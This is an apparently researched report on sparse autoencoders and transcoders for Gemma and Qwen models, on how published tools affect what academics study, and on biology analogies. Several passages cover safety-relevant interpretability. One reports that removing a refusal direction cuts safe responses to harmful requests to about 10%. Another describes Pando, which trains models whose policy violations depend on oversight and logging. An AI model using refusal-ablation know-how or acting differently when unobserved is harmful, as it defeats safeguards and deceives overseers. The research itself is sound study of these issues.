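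Google's choice of random seed may have affected at least one outside study. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers and reported good results. Paulo and Belrose think these results probably depend on the shared seed. Latents that start in the same direction may end up similar for that reason, even if the two layers represent concepts differently.

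The disagreement between seeds may matter less than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable latents mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Their individual directions differ between runs, but together they tend to occupy the same region of activation space. Claims about common, stable latents are therefore safer than claims about rare ones.

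A researcher needs SAEs trained from several random seeds to tell the two apart. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling latents from different runs. Outsiders using Google's files can try this only at the few settings for which Google repeated the training.

### Training data

An SAE learns only from the activations it is trained on, so the choice of text affects which concepts get a latent. Lieberum and colleagues trained the first Gemma Scope SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. In tests on different parts of the Pile, the SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspected that the SAEs did poorly on the proceedings because the training text was mostly English. A researcher studying how Gemma 2 handles Finnish might therefore mistake a weakness of the SAE for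 one of the model.

Concepts from conversations can also be rare in web text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which SAEs trained on chat data could approximate a model's refusal direction. In a small Qwen chat model, one latent from an SAE trained on chat logs approximated that direction better than 32 latents from an SAE trained on general text.

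Neither Google nor Alibaba has released the pretraining text it used. McDougall and colleagues trained Google's base-model tools on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, and the Qwen team used samples of its in-house pretraining data. Outsiders can test the finished SAEs on any text they like, but they can't retrain them on the same data with another width or seed. If a concept has no latent, they also can't count how often it occurred in the data, which would help explain the absence. The chat data behind Google's tuned-model tools is easier to imitate, but Google adapted those tools from the base-model ones, so repeating their training exactly would still require the private data.

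### Base and instruction-tuned models

An SAE trained on a base model often works on the tuned version as well, so researchers often don't need to train a second one. Galichin and colleagues tested this on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. Switching from general text to chat text increased the unexplained variation by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the tuned one added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, perhaps because their pretraining data already included many conversations. Transfer can fail when tuning changes a model a lot, as happened with the first-generation Gemma 2B.

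A good reconstruction does not guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens for which the base and tuned models had clearly different activations. The SAE still described the tuned model's activations fairly well, but with largely different latents. They concluded that tuning mainly changes when existing concepts become active.

Their test case was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents whose activity in the tuned model differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and combined them to approximate the model's refusal direction. When they removed this combined direction from the tuned model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they chose the 64 latents using the base model's activity instead, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets shared five latents. The base model's dictionary therefore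 contained the latents needed to approximate the refusal direction, but the team could identify them only by running the tuned model. A label based on a latent's activity in the base model may be wrong for the tuned model.

Researchers do mix the base and tuned versions. *CodeCircuit* (2026), an attempt to judge from a model's internals whether the code it writes is correct, uses the tuned Gemma 2 2B with transcoders that Google trained on the base version. Lieberum and colleagues checked transfer only for residual-stream SAEs, so their result does not directly support this combination.

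### Layers and the cost of tracing across them

A model can hold the same information at different token positions in different layers. Chanin and colleagues tested which latents in Gemma 2 2B supply a word's first letter, but could do so only up to layer 17 of 26. In later layers, attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, so changing the original word's activations has little effect. A researcher with an SAE for only one late layer could easily conclude that the model never uses the information at that word.

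Following a computation from layer to layer requires tools at every layer. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues give the shortest descriptions, but their many decoders make them very large in deep models. With L layers, m latents per layer and a residual stream of d numbers, the encoders and decoders together contain

    d × m × [ L + L(L+1)/2 ]

parameters, leaving out small terms. An ordinary transcoder for every layer would need only d × m × 2L. As L grows, the cross-layer version grows with its square.

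*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training these tools, gives settings for Llama 3.2 1B. That model has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and the transcoder has 65,536 latents per layer. The formula gives about 20 billion parameters for the transcoder, while the language model has little more than 1 billion. Training took 17.5 hours on eight H100 processors, which a well-equipped university group could have the hardware to do. The trained transcoder captured about 75% of the variation in the feed-forward outputs.

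Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. A cross-layer transcoder for it with the same ratio of latents to stream size would have about 1.8 trillion parameters, or 88 times as many. That is comparable in scale to the entire Gemma Scope 2 suite.

The memory requirement is harder to avoid than the computation. McDougall and colleagues skipped most calculations for inactive latents, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. But the decoders still took up memory, so the team spread them over many processors, and even Google did not go beyond its 1B model.

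Outsiders with less hardware cover fewer layers or use simpler tools. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder for only two layers of a chess-playing model and attributes this limit partly to computing constraints. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 H200 processors to train a separate transcoder for each layer of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

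### An example: tracing a refusal in a 27B model

Suppose a user describes a toxic chemical without naming it and asks a chat model how to make it, and the model refuses. A researcher suspects that the model first identifies the chemical, then links it to danger, and finally refuses. Google and Alibaba each offer tools for a tuned model with 27 billion parameters.

**With Gemma 3 27B**, the researcher can use Google's single-layer transcoders, which cover all 62 layers of the tuned version. Hanna and Piotrowski's library, *circuit-tracer*, builds attribution graphs from ready-made transcoders like these. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of the tuned Gemma 3 4B, gives the formula for the strength of each link:

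    influence of latent s on latent t = a_s × w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activity of latent s, and the weight w is how much latent t's score changes per unit of that activity. If the latent for the chemical has an activity of 5 and its link to a "danger" latent has a weight of 0.2, it adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the "danger" latent's score.

The researcher has to accept several approximations:

- **Repeated latents.** Without a cross-layer transcoder, a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as ten separate latents. The researcher has to decide which belong together, so the number of steps in the graph is partly a matter of judgement. Cross-layer transcoders carry the opposite risk, because their training can reward them for replacing a chain of real steps with a shortcut.
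- **Errors.** Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains the usual correction, which is to add back whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The graph then matches the model's real output on that prompt, but part of the influence comes from error terms that nobody can interpret.
- **Attention.** The method holds attention patterns fixed. The graph can show that information about the chemical reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to a particular clue.
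- **Width and sparsity.** A full trace needs tools at every layer, which leaves two widths and two L0 values. The wider transcoders contain about 175 billion parameters across the 62 layers, more than six times as many as the model itself, so a group with limited memory may have to use the narrow ones.

Memory can be a constraint even with small models. The *CodeCircuit* experiments, which ran on a single GPU, kept at most 8,192 latents in each graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

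With Qwen3.5-27B, the researcher has residual-stream SAEs for all 64 layers. The researcher can use them to find the layer where a latent for the chemical first becomes active and to check whether a "danger" latent follows, but not to identify which attention or feed-forward block produced either latent. The standard tracing method requires transcoders, which the researcher doesn't have for this model.

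Instead, the researcher can switch off a latent in one layer and record which latents change in a later one. With 100 active latents per token and a prompt of 50 tokens, testing every latent in one layer separately takes 5,000 runs of the model. Gradient-based estimates are faster but less exact. The Qwen team also reports training its SAEs on pretraining data, so the SAEs may poorly cover concepts specific to chat, such as refusal, even though they describe the tuned model.

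The two sets of tools support different claims about the refusal:

| Claim | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the "danger" latent stops the refusal | Can be tested directly | Can be tested directly |
| The feed-forward block in layer 30 links the chemical to danger | Supported approximately, by that layer's transcoder | Not supported without new tools |
| The graph contains every step | Not supported, because of errors and fixed attention | Not supported |
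| The same latents appear with another random seed | Can be tested at four depths, for one setting | Cannot be tested without training more SAEs |
| Tuning created the link to refusal | Weak evidence at best | Cannot be tested with the released SAEs |

Even in Google's paired tools, similar latents are weak evidence that tuning reused an existing concept. The tuned versions began as copies of the base versions, so some of their latents may look alike for that reason alone.

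The researcher could instead study Gemma 3 1B with its cross-layer transcoders. If the smaller model also refuses, its trace may be clearer, but the 27B model could arrive at the same answer in a different way.

### When a probe or a steering vector is enough

Researchers can answer many questions about a model without a learned dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as requests about dangerous and harmless chemicals. A steering vector is often the average activation on one group of examples minus the average on another. Anyone who can run the model from its weights can compute both, at any layer and on either version.

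The simpler methods often work better, too. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as a probe did. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines whether Gemma 2's activations reveal that a question is answerable. Probes on the residual stream did better than SAE latents on the kind of question they were trained on, while the SAE latents generalized inconsistently to other kinds. In the refusal experiments by Galichin and colleagues, 64 latents only approximated the target, which was itself a difference between two averages.

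In the 27B example, the researcher could train a "dangerous chemical" probe at each layer to see where that information becomes readable, then subtract the corresponding direction to test whether the refusal depends on it. The researcher would need only the weights from Google or Alibaba for both steps.

Both methods require the researcher to know what to look for. A probe needs labels, so it will not reveal an intermediate step that nobody thought of. A probe can also detect information in the activations that the model does not use, which is why the steering test matters. The developer's choices of width, seed and layers most limit research that aims to discover unknown steps or map how they connect.

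## Do academics study the models that developers make easiest to study?

Academics who look inside language models mostly work on models they can download, and a few model families account for much of the published research. Some also say that access determines which projects they take on. It is much less certain that a particular release, such as Gemma Scope, leads them to pick one open model over another, because models with good tools are often also small, cheap to run and familiar. The best causal evidence that access to research tools changes what scientists study comes from biology.

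### Which models appear in published research

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) made one of the most detailed counts, though it covers only research on what language models know about syntax. They searched Google Scholar, followed the references in six earlier reviews and found 636 candidate articles published by the end of July 2025. They kept the 337 that tested transformers' knowledge of syntax and recorded 3,074 separate results from them.

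BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of those results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, and the BERT variants RoBERTa and mBERT) account for 62%. Anyone can download the weights of all four.

These percentages are shares of results, and one large study can contribute hundreds. For one group of grammatical phenomena, a single study supplied 77% of the accuracy scores that Graichen and colleagues analysed. The review also includes many studies that tested only a model's outputs, and the team classed 140 of the 337 articles as mechanistic.

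BERT's share partly reflects when the research took place. BERT is a bidirectional model, which means it reads the words on both sides of a gap. Chatbots use causal models, which predict the next word from the ones before it. Of the articles in the review, 59% studied only bidirectional models, 28% only causal ones, and 13% compared the two. But causal models have dominated in later years, so researchers do switch models, although slowly. Graichen and colleagues think BERT was popular partly because it was available early, but also because it performed well and suited many research questions. They did not test this explanation.

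*Modelpedia* (2026), a more recent and much broader source, catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models. A language model extracted them from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025, and most come from the 2025 conference. Among language models, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families appear most often.

The catalogue is a prototype. The team ranked papers by how relevant their abstracts and reviews seemed, then processed only about the top 15%. A second language model confirmed all the findings, but disagreed with the choice of most important measurement in about 20% of entries. The catalogue also covers far more than interpretability and does not separate academic papers from company ones.

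GPT ranks near the top even though outsiders can't download GPT-4, which suggests that researchers don't choose models by openness alone. They can easily send it questions, and its popularity makes the answers interesting. In this case, access seems to affect which methods researchers use more than which models they study. Most findings in *Modelpedia* come from comparing measurements without changing anything inside the model. The findings that come from an intervention mostly involve open models.

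In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found a similar division. The three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. They collected 242 papers from 2019 to 2024, after removing duplicates, that used open models in ways that require the weights. They also reviewed about 200 papers that mention GPT-4 or Claude 3, and found that researchers who used those closed models almost always just prompted them.

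Of the papers that needed model weights, 87% had academic authors, 50% had company authors, and about 35% had both. Miller and colleagues warn that the 87% is not evidence that universities depend on open weights more than companies do, because academics are also the most likely to publish. Only 27% of the papers examined a model's internals. The most common use of the weights, in 67% of the papers, was fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

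The CSET study also gives a count for each model family, but these counts can't serve as a ranking of all model families because Miller and colleagues chose eight families before they looked for papers. They started from download figures and a performance leaderboard, considered only families released by April 2024, and added two Qwen families that had missed one of the thresholds to better represent Chinese models. Gemma and Pythia are not among the eight, so they would be missing from the counts however many papers used them.

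For each family, the team then searched titles and abstracts for its name and reviewed at most the 100 most-cited papers:

| Model family | Papers found, with two or more citations | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,163 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2 | 522 | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon | 229 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 3 | 226 | 100 | 50 |
| Mistral | 197 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen | 35 | 35 | 11 |
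| Qwen1.5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Phi-3 | 11 | 11 | 6 |

Reviewing at most 100 of the most-cited papers per family can change which family ranks higher. Of the reviewed papers, 66 for Mistral and 49 for GPT-2 needed weights, but the search found almost six times as many papers for GPT-2. If the same shares held for the unreviewed papers, GPT-2 would have about 570 papers that needed weights and Mistral about 130. These estimates are only illustrative, because less-cited papers may differ from the top 100. The families also had different amounts of time to attract research, since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and Phi-3 in 2024.

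An older study, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), recorded how researchers got access to the models they studied in 66 AI safety papers. Company researchers used only their own organization's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in 1 of 18. Ten of the academic papers relied on open models, five on a programming interface (API) and two on a mixture. Of the 25 interpretability papers in the whole sample, none relied on an API alone.

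Bucknall and Trager began with the publications of five AI organizations and added papers that cited them, so the sample leans towards topics that companies care about. Eighteen academic papers is also a small number. The absence of API-only interpretability papers in the sample is still unsurprising, since APIs rarely give access to a model's activations.

### What researchers say about their choices

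Paper counts can't show why a team chose its model, but papers sometimes give a reason. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help someone predict a model's decisions when the model's own explanation is missing or false. The researchers trained 720 versions of the tuned Gemma 2 2B, each to follow a hidden rule. In one scenario, the rule determines whether the model violates a safety policy, and it might depend on the level of oversight, the estimated risk and whether anyone is keeping logs.

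The team says it chose this model for "fast iteration and compatibility with existing interpretability tooling", naming Gemma Scope and *circuit-tracer*. The project needed 72 million training examples, 100,000 for each version. A 27-billion-parameter model would have taken roughly ten times as much computation per example, so the team might have picked a small model even without the tools. The tools better explain why it picked Gemma over other small models.

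When the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods based on gradients improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that the less successful methods mostly reflected which facts appeared in the prompt, and revealed little about which of those facts determined the decision. The team used base-model tools on a tuned model, which may have contributed to the weak results. The gradient methods need only the weights, so the team could have obtained its main positive result with a model that had no published SAEs.

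*CodeCircuit* and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also used ready-made transcoders. This fits the idea that available tools draw researchers to a model, but a team can also choose a model first and then look for tools that work with it.

Earlier experiments can also influence which model researchers choose. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 small models on ordinary English and on versions of English with unnatural rules, such as reversing every sentence. They based the experiment partly on a 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues, who had also used GPT-2. Using the same kind of model makes the two sets of results easier to compare. Wang and Ma also mention that they lacked hardware, but they give this as a reason for using simple sentences, not for choosing GPT-2.

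Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers for their 2023 report. Seven, all working mainly in academia, said access to suitable models was a major factor in which projects they pursued. One said their lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but would have to drop the project without a practical way to fine-tune a suitable model. Open weights did not solve that problem, because fine-tuning the largest open models was too expensive and complicated.

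Seven of the 12 also brought up abilities that appear only in large models. One described telling a model that x stands for one word and y for another, then using x and y in the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 could follow this easily, while an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled. The researcher questioned whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could hardly do the task.

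These accounts are stronger evidence than the paper counts in one respect, because the researchers describe decisions that access changed. Counts miss abandoned projects, which produce no papers. But 12 people are a small sample, and they were describing what they would have done under other circumstances. Open models have also become far more capable since 2023, so tasks that were out of reach then may be easy to study now. The interviews were about access to models and took place before Gemma Scope, so Bucknall and Trager could not ask whether published SAEs influence a researcher's choice.

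### Other explanations for the same pattern

The causal claim is that fewer academics would study Gemma 2 if Google had never published Gemma Scope. Papers that use both are consistent with this claim, but several other causes would also explain them.

Hardware is the most obvious one. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take about 4 gigabytes of memory for a 2-billion-parameter model, 54 for a 27-billion-parameter model and 140 for a 70-billion-parameter model. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes, and an experiment needs more memory for activations and sometimes gradients. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers with limited computing power often find smaller open models more attractive. A student with one ordinary graphics card would choose from the smallest models whether or not they came with SAEs.

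A team can also run many more experiments on a small model for the same money. This helps researchers who want to train hundreds of models, as Zhong and colleagues did, or to switch off thousands of latents one at a time.

Some research questions require a particular kind of release. Miller and colleagues note that training data and intermediate checkpoints influence which models researchers choose, and that their own focus on popular, high-performing models excluded models that offer them. A researcher who wants to know when a mechanism forms during training has a good reason to use Pythia even if another family has better SAEs. That choice still depends on what a developer released, but not on interpretability artifacts.

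Familiarity with a model also saves time. A team that has already written code for GPT-2 or Gemma 2 knows the model's quirks and can compare new results with old ones. Tutorials and courses probably add to this effect, because students who learn the methods on one model finish with working code for it. The effect is plausible, but the paper counts can't measure it.

The influence could also run in the opposite direction. Google and Alibaba may provide tools for those of their models that researchers already use, and outsiders train SAEs for models they want to study. Popular models would then have more tools even if the tools attracted no researchers.

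Researchers can separate these causes only in cases where access changed for reasons unrelated to how interesting the object of study was. Economists and biologists have found a few such cases in their own fields.

### When engineered mice became easier to obtain

In the late 1990s, academics suddenly gained easier access to hundreds of types of genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for making them and had set strict conditions on academic use. One technique, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in selected tissues. The other, Onco, produces mice that are prone to cancer.

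DuPont then signed two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agreements gave academics a free license, removed DuPont's claims on later discoveries, and made the mice available through the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier. According to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*, the terms applied to research that NIH conducted or supported, while DuPont could still profit from commercial uses.

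Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated the agreements as a natural experiment. Each type of mouse has a journal article describing how scientists first created it, and researchers who later use the mouse usually cite that article. The team tracked citations to more than 2,000 of these articles, about 10% of which described mice covered by the agreements. The rest described mice made with other techniques or mice with natural mutations.

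This comparison is called difference-in-differences. If an article about a covered mouse received 10 citations a year before the agreement and 12 afterwards, while articles about other mice fell from 10 to 9 over the same period, the estimated effect would be 2 − (−1) = 3 citations a year. This assumes that the article about the covered mouse would otherwise have lost one citation a year too. Mouse researchers had not expected the agreements, so they are unlikely to have changed their plans in advance.

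Citations to the covered mice rose significantly. An earlier draft of the study put the increase at 20% to 40%, according to Williams (2012) in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used many keywords that nobody had previously connected with the mouse.

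The type of research that increased depended on the earlier restrictions. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain at all, and the agreement led to more basic research with them. Onco mice had been available, but researchers needed separate licenses as they moved towards applications, and research with these mice increased in applied journals. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version, adds that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

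This is good evidence that easier access causes more research, because the mice stayed the same and only the terms of access changed. It also gives some reason to doubt that releases make research narrower, since the work on each covered mouse became more varied.

The study can't show whether the field as a whole became more varied. If a laboratory switched from one of the other mice to a Cre-lox mouse, citations to the first would fall and those to the second would rise. The method would count both changes as part of the effect, even though the total amount of research stayed the same. Such a switch is still relevant to whether access influences what scientists choose, but the 20% to 40% may include work that moved from elsewhere.

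### When a company restricted gene data for two years

Williams studied a restriction on data, which resembles a model release more than a supply of mice does. Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing human genes. Celera published its draft in 2001, but restricted the use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research but could not redistribute it, and anyone with a commercial purpose had to negotiate a license. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of the restricted genes.

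Of the 27,882 genes in the study, 1,682 were under Celera's restrictions at some point. By 2009, these genes averaged 1.2 papers each about their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of the restricted genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

This first comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's share contained fewer of them. Williams therefore made two further comparisons:

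- **The same gene before and after.** While a gene was under restriction, researchers published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on it. That is a reduction of about 45% relative to the average gene.
- **Early and late release.** The public project freed 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict the year in which the project freed it, so the timing was close to random. Genes freed in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as the others, but scientists still knew of links to traits for fewer of them several years later.

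Across her tests, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced research and product development by 20% to 30%. The last comparison suggests that even one extra year of restriction can have lasting effects.

The result may not apply fully to academics, because they could already use Celera's data for non-commercial work. Some of the missing research could have come from companies, or from academics who hoped to sell a test later. Williams compares restricted genes with unrestricted ones and does not ask what would have happened without Celera, whose competition may have sped up the public project. Similarly, evidence that a restrictive release leads to less research than an open one does not show that it is worse than no release.

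### Proteins that came with tools, and proteins that didn't

A chemical probe is a molecule that switches one particular protein on or off, so that biologists can see what the protein does. As with a published SAE, a specialist makes it for one object of study, and many other researchers can then use it.

In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) examined whether such probes influence which proteins scientists study. They focused on 48 nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Scientists had discovered about 30 of these in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Drug companies tried to develop probes for all of them but succeeded with only some, so whether a receptor got a probe depended partly on chemistry and less on how interesting it had seemed beforehand.

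The team then counted entries for each receptor in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. In 2009, the 19 most studied receptors all had a high-quality probe that anyone could buy, compared with only 2 of the other 29. Interest in a receptor also tended to rise after its probe came out. Of the 12 most-cited papers on the whole family, two introduced a probe and the other ten used one.

Quality and availability both mattered. Scientists had described molecules for many of the neglected receptors, but these worked poorly in cells or were not for sale. Even with an impressive paper, a tool does little to attract research if nobody else can use it. The molecules may be the closest parallel to SAEs that outsiders can only browse, such as the one for GPT-4.

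The association is striking, but Isserlin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it is causal. A receptor for which chemists can find a good probe may also be easier to study in other ways. Companies may have invested more in probes that showed early medical promise, and that promise would have attracted academics too. The study does not estimate how many papers a probe adds.

Research can concentrate on a few subjects without any help from tools, as it has in other protein families. Ion channels, which let charged particles through cell membranes, had few specific probes, yet 10% of them attracted half of the ion channel research in 2009. Links to disease explained this pattern well. BERT's large share of the research on syntax could likewise have arisen without special tools.

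Researchers also tend to keep studying the same subjects for a long time. Among protein kinases, another large family, the 50 most popular members accounted for 84% of PubMed entries up to 2002. In 2009, years after the human genome sequence had revealed the whole family, they still accounted for 74%. The 300 least popular kinases received only 5%. Isserlin and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers building up expertise in one system and to funders asking for preliminary results, which are easier to produce for a protein that others have already studied. They add that reviewers are more comfortable when a new result fits existing knowledge.

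Three neglected kinases became widely studied during that decade, after geneticists had linked them to human diseases. A neglected language model could similarly attract more research if it turned out to show an important behaviour.

### How far the comparison holds, and a better test

The two studies with the strongest designs, on mice and gene data, examine the effects of removing restrictions on something that already exists. Publishing a model's weights also removes such restrictions. Gemma Scope, by contrast, is a new tool that Google created for models anyone could already download. Its closest parallel is the chemical probe, for which the causal evidence is weakest.

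AI researchers also have more substitutes than biologists do. A biologist without the right mouse may need months to breed one, while a research group without an SAE can often train a small one for a single layer or use a linear probe. Published tools may therefore affect the choice of model less than access to mice affected biology. But the effect could be just as strong for tools that few universities could afford to make, such as a full set of transcoders for a large model.

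The two fields also differ in pace. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, and the genes were just as relevant afterwards. A language model can become much less interesting to researchers in that time, so a delay might prevent more research than it did in genetics. On the other hand, researchers who move to new models every year may be less attached to the ones they used before.

Language model releases also provide natural experiments. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and interpretability tools for it in December. A researcher could count the interpretability papers on Gemma 3 before and after December and compare the trend with that of a similar model that received no new tools. Qwen-Scope allows a comparison within one family, because it has SAEs for Qwen3 1.7B and 8B but not for the 4B model. If the SAEs affect which models academics study, the number of papers on the 4B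 model should have fallen relative to the other two after the release. Transcoders from outside teams would complicate the result, so the researcher would have to count papers that use SAEs separately from those that don't.

Researchers' choice of layers could provide an even clearer test. All layers of a model share its license, hardware requirements and reputation, so these can't explain why a team studies one layer rather than the next. Google published its widest choice of SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. There are good scientific reasons to study layers near the middle of a model, but few to prefer layer 12 to layer 11 or 13. If papers study these two layers much more often than the ones next to them, Google's release is by far the most likely cause.

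## Do developers also influence which questions academics ask?

Publishing a tool makes some research possible but doesn't determine how researchers will use it. Two groups can download the same SAEs, and one may trace how a model adds numbers while the other tests whether SAEs work at all. A developer influences the question only if it leads academics to ask something they would not otherwise have asked with the same files.

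The two kinds of influence overlap because some questions need particular materials. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), a statement from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of Olmo 3. They showed that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Outsiders can't repeat that study on Gemma or Qwen because Google and Alibaba keep their pretraining text private.

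Developers also suggest questions more directly. They publish lists of open problems, contribute to courses, mentor junior researchers, write papers with academics and announce changes in their own priorities.

### Lists of open problems

The technical paper on Gemma Scope 2 ends with 22 open problems. McDougall and colleagues devote seven of them to practical uses, such as explaining why a jailbreak succeeds or finding out whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal. Three concern circuits, four concern the properties of SAEs, and four apply SAEs to older questions, such as what fine-tuning changes inside a model. In the last four, they invite outsiders to challenge the method, for instance by finding tasks on which simpler techniques do better.

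Only one of the 22 problems, how Gemma 3 4B adds numbers, names a particular model. The first Gemma Scope paper had posed the same question about Gemma 2 2B, so Google moved this question to a new model along with the tools. Academics could pursue most of the other problems on any model with suitable SAEs or transcoders.

The list also reflects Google's reduced enthusiasm for new SAE architectures. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team instead complains that researchers mostly find, inspect and label latents, and seldom use them to build better models.

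One of the Qwen team's proposals is to check benchmarks for redundancy by recording which latents are active at the last token of each question. If most questions activate the same latents, the benchmark is probably redundant, and a developer could use fewer questions. Testing many models on every question takes a lot of compute, while this check needs only one model and its SAE. In another proposal, the team strengthens latents linked to repetition so that the model produces examples of endless repetition, which are otherwise rare, and then trains the model to avoid them.

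Both companies therefore steer readers towards applications, but Google's list is mostly about finding what is wrong with a model, while Alibaba's examples are mostly about improving a product. Academics can still use Qwen's SAEs to look for hidden goals, and the Qwen team hopes outsiders will discover new mechanisms and uses it did not think of.

Companies also help write lists of open problems for the whole field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits and universities such as Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. It has so many authors that a reader can't tell which problems came from the companies. Researchers have since used the list to support quite different agendas. Google DeepMind's team cited it for the flaws of SAEs, while the Qwen team cited it for the view that practical uses of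 SAEs need more attention.

### Courses, mentors and co-authors

ARENA is a training course for people who want to do technical AI safety research. When Google released Gemma Scope 2, its team announced that the course's exercises would switch from the 2024 suite to the new one. Students who do these exercises learn how to load Google's files and what a typical SAE project looks like. That could affect what they study later, but the announcement is evidence only of what the course would teach.

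Mentoring gives a developer's staff a more direct say in what a junior researcher works on. One of the main studies critical of SAEs came out of MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led the study, with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as their mentor. Their post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that classifiers built on SAE latents did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even in difficult conditions where the two had hoped they would.

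Kantamneni and Engels published the full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), with Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind and Max Tegmark of MIT. SAEs had first looked useful for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but the team got similar results with simpler methods. Nanda may have influenced the choice of question, but the work he supervised counted against a method in which his employer, Google, had invested heavily.

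Anthropic's fellowship program has produced work that stays closer to the company's own methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, the technique for reading a model's intermediate steps that Anthropic released in July. The original method averages measurements from many positions in a text equally, although some are very noisy. Kola Ayonrinde, the fellow who led the project, grouped similar activations, made a separate measurement for each group and combined the measurements with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The new version identified intermediate steps more reliably in the pair's tests.

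Anthropic clearly influenced the question in this case, because there would have been no Jacobian lens to improve without its paper. The project is weaker evidence about universities, since a fellow works within a company's program, while a professor with separate funding has more freedom to ignore Anthropic's latest method.

### AxBench: Google's tools used against SAEs

In January 2025, a team based mainly at Stanford used Gemma Scope to question the value of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared how well SAEs and simpler methods detect from a model's activations whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and how well they steer the model to include that concept in its answer.

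The team tested the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each of the four layers, it sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Google's SAEs. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary answers without it. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

The detection test also included deliberately difficult texts, which used related words in a different sense. Wu and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

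For steering, the team gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept. It used five to choose how strongly to intervene and the other five to measure the result. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

    score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

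Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for forcing a concept into an answer that makes no sense.

These are the average results for the main methods:

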